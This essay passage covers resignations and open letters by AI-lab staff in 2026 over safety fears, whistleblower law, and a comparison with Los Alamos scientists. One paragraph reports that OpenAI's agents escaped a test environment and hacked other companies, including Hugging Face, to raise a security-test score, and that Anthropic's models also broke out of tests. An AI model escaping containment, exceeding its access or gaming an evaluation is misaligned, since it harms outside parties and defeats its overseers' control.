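- In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left with a warning that the world was "in peril". According to Futurism's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he meant several connected crises, not only AI, and said that employees faced repeated pressure to set aside their values.
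- In July, Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over a contract with the Pentagon. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports his complaint that it set no binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google replied that it still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.
- On 8 September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".
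- In early October, David Robinson left OpenAI, where he had led transparency work on the safety team. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes his essay in The Atlantic about the company's reliance on trial and error. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), a second-hand account, he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures.
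- In early December, Vie McCoy left OpenAI. In the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा*, McCoy's reason is that the work there was not helping to prevent permanent human powerlessness, which McCoy thinks more likely than extinction. McCoy also wanted to run a new campaign full-time.

Coxon's resignation had by far the largest audience. He was a 27-year-old mathematician who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his first thought, "I can't be part of this anymore", which was about his own complicity. He concluded only later that resigning publicly might also do some good.

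He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they were in a race because "they believe no one else will act responsibly". He did not accuse Anthropic of any particular wrong. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. He mainly revealed what his colleagues believed, including that some of them privately called the next year or two "crunch time".

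Three safety researchers who had stayed at Anthropic backed Coxon's account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. He added that current models do not pose that threat, and that the company is trying its best but does not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

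These replies are good evidence that the fear is sincere but much weaker evidence that it is correct, since the people who build a technology are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

The size of Coxon's audience doesn't help to settle that either. His post had more than 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's seven months earlier. Lichtenberg notes that most of what Coxon said was not new. He thinks the public was readier to listen because it had turned against data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. In a recent survey, 64 percent of respondents said that building them so fast was not a good thing. He also suggests there may have been an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned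 the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, agrees that the audience had changed more than the message. If they are right, the next person to resign cannot count on a large audience.

### What followed

Senator Ted Cruz responded within about two days, calling the risk "scary as hell". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the debate behind one bill. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said within days of his warning that AI development needed to slow down.

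Two of them were already moving that way. In July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a statement about slowing development if necessary, and Altman had said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Coxon did not have to change their minds, though he may have led them to say it sooner or more plainly.

On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on the dangers of AI. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo among the witnesses, and reports that the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited other employees to come forward, openly or in confidence. Coxon testified that he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI. Menin asked the companies to estimate the probability of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether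 it was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none of these was "remotely acceptable".

A city has little power over companies that operate worldwide, and no obvious halt followed. *AI #196*, a late-November newsletter by thezvi, reports that OpenAI had proposed a way to measure the pace of development and had released two new models. The same month, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

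OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 because of a security breach, not a resignation. In July its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get a higher score on a security test. Altman says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. About a week later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken out of tests. According to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. They announced all this weeks before Coxon resigned.

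### Staff who stayed and spoke together

Many more people have signed letters than have resigned. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. A copy of the list made that day (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324. Fortune (2026) names Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, but 267 of the first 1,134 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously.

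The statement's signatories asked for less than Coxon did. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. They argued that no company or country can slow down alone, because the others would overtake it. In a response reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The company said it hoped to contribute to work on this led by the US government.

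OpenAI could easily agree to the statement because it did not yet require anything of the company or the people who signed. The physicists who signed the Star Wars pledge in the 1980s had promised to turn down money, while these employees could sign and go back to work on the next model. But they did make it respectable to discuss slowing down, and they could keep pressing for it as employees.

Staff had less success when they asked for something their employers did not want to give. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging the companies not to give in to pressure to loosen limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to allow the use of its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.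 Google later signed its contract with the Pentagon anyway. Turner had organised a petition signed by more than 250 employees and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative, and he resigned when these failed. A similar protest against Maven had worked in 2018, but that contract was small for Google, and no rival had been punished for turning the Pentagon down.

### What the law protects

No general law in the United States protects someone who tells the public that an AI system is dangerous. The most specific protection is in California, where several of the main companies are based. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids a developer of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for a disclosure, or to prevent one by contract. It applies only if three conditions hold:

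1. The employee's job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents.
2. The employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
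3. The employee tells the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

The act also makes the largest developers set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The act does not cover telling a newspaper, the public or an independent researcher. Coxon would probably not have qualified, because he trained models rather than assessing their risks, and his warning about a race between companies hardly described a specific danger. But he did not need the act, because he gave opinions about the industry and revealed no technical secrets.

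New York's labour law protects a wider group, including former employees and some contractors, but likewise only if they go to a supervisor or a public body. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. They can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent, but the person must still be reporting a breach of the law. Much of what worries people who resign, such as training a more capable model before anyone understands the last one, may be legal.

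A case at OpenAI shows how much it matters whom researchers tell. Shortly before the New York hearing, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. All three had warned inside the company about new designs that might be harder to understand or control. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns". The researchers dispute this and say the company never explained in writing what they had allegedly mishandled.

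California's act would not help them if OpenAI is right about the reason, since its list of recipients does not include outside researchers. It might help if the real reason was their internal warnings and the danger they described was specific enough. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Dwyer told the hearing she had not been involved in the decision, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. The Council was considering new protections for whistleblowers and a proposal to give them a share of any fines. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but KSAT still described Congress as inactive on AI in October 2026.

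### Leave, stay or never join?

People who fear a catastrophe disagree about whether to work for these companies. Those who stay can argue that someone has to make the systems safe, and that much of that work requires access to the most capable models. If everyone who is worried leaves, the people who are not worried will decide what to release. This argument has some support from 2024, when OpenAI dissolved its team for controlling very capable systems after the team's leaders left. Although the three researchers lost their jobs, OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with them that keeping models open to monitoring required an industry-wide commitment.

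The case for leaving is that concerned employees may make a reckless project look careful without making it much safer. McCoy gave this kind of reason. The most disputed resignations are those of Anthropic's founders, who quit OpenAI in 2021 and set up a company that has always presented itself as the more cautious one. Coxon thinks the company is now in the race it was supposed to improve. Its defenders can reply that the race would have happened without it, with less careful companies in front. The dispute can't be settled because no one can observe what would have happened without Anthropic.

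Someone who never joins contributes nothing to the danger and has no shares to lose. Refusal was also the cleanest choice for Meitner and Born. But only someone who has worked at an AI company can report what its staff say in private, which is what made Coxon worth listening to. Researchers can now work on safety outside the companies, at non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, though these depend on the companies for access. When METR assessed OpenAI's safety systems in 2026, it said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

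Much of the disagreement is about whether a particular job reduces the danger more than it speeds up the race, and the answer can differ from person to person. Coxon's work made models more capable, so on his own view he had little reason to stay. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour has more reason to stay. Rather than simply telling his former colleagues to quit, Coxon asked whether they would put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions.

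### How far the comparison with Los Alamos holds

The AI companies resemble Los Alamos most in their fear of a rival. Many physicists joined because they feared Hitler might get the bomb first, and Coxon described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China among people at Anthropic. Individual workers were similarly replaceable. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and nothing suggests that its work stopped when he left.

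But Rotblat learned that the German bomb project had already ended, which removed his reason for working. An AI researcher is unlikely to get similar news, because the rival companies are real and each one's progress gives the others a reason to hurry. Anyone who joined a company to keep a worse one from winning can go on using that justification indefinitely.

Leaving is also easier now. Coxon could publish his reasons the day he resigned, while Rotblat waited forty years to publish his. Leike had a new job at a rival within weeks, although an employee who makes such a move may slow one company only to help its competitor. AI researchers don't face a draft, whereas the Navy sent George Reynolds to Los Alamos after he had turned down the job as a civilian.

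Company shares are an obstacle to resigning that the physicists did not have. Coxon left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, which made his sincerity easier to believe. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. But he still owned shares in OpenAI. In November he called them "blood money" but said he liked money. After people mocked him, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

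Few people have left AI laboratories on grounds of conscience, even without wartime secrecy or a draft. More than 1,300 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", but only a handful are known to have resigned over similar fears in 2026. This makes it harder to believe that secrecy and the draft were the main reasons so few scientists left Los Alamos. Most of the physicists who had doubts thought they could do more good by staying, and many AI researchers who fear a catastrophe seem to think the same.
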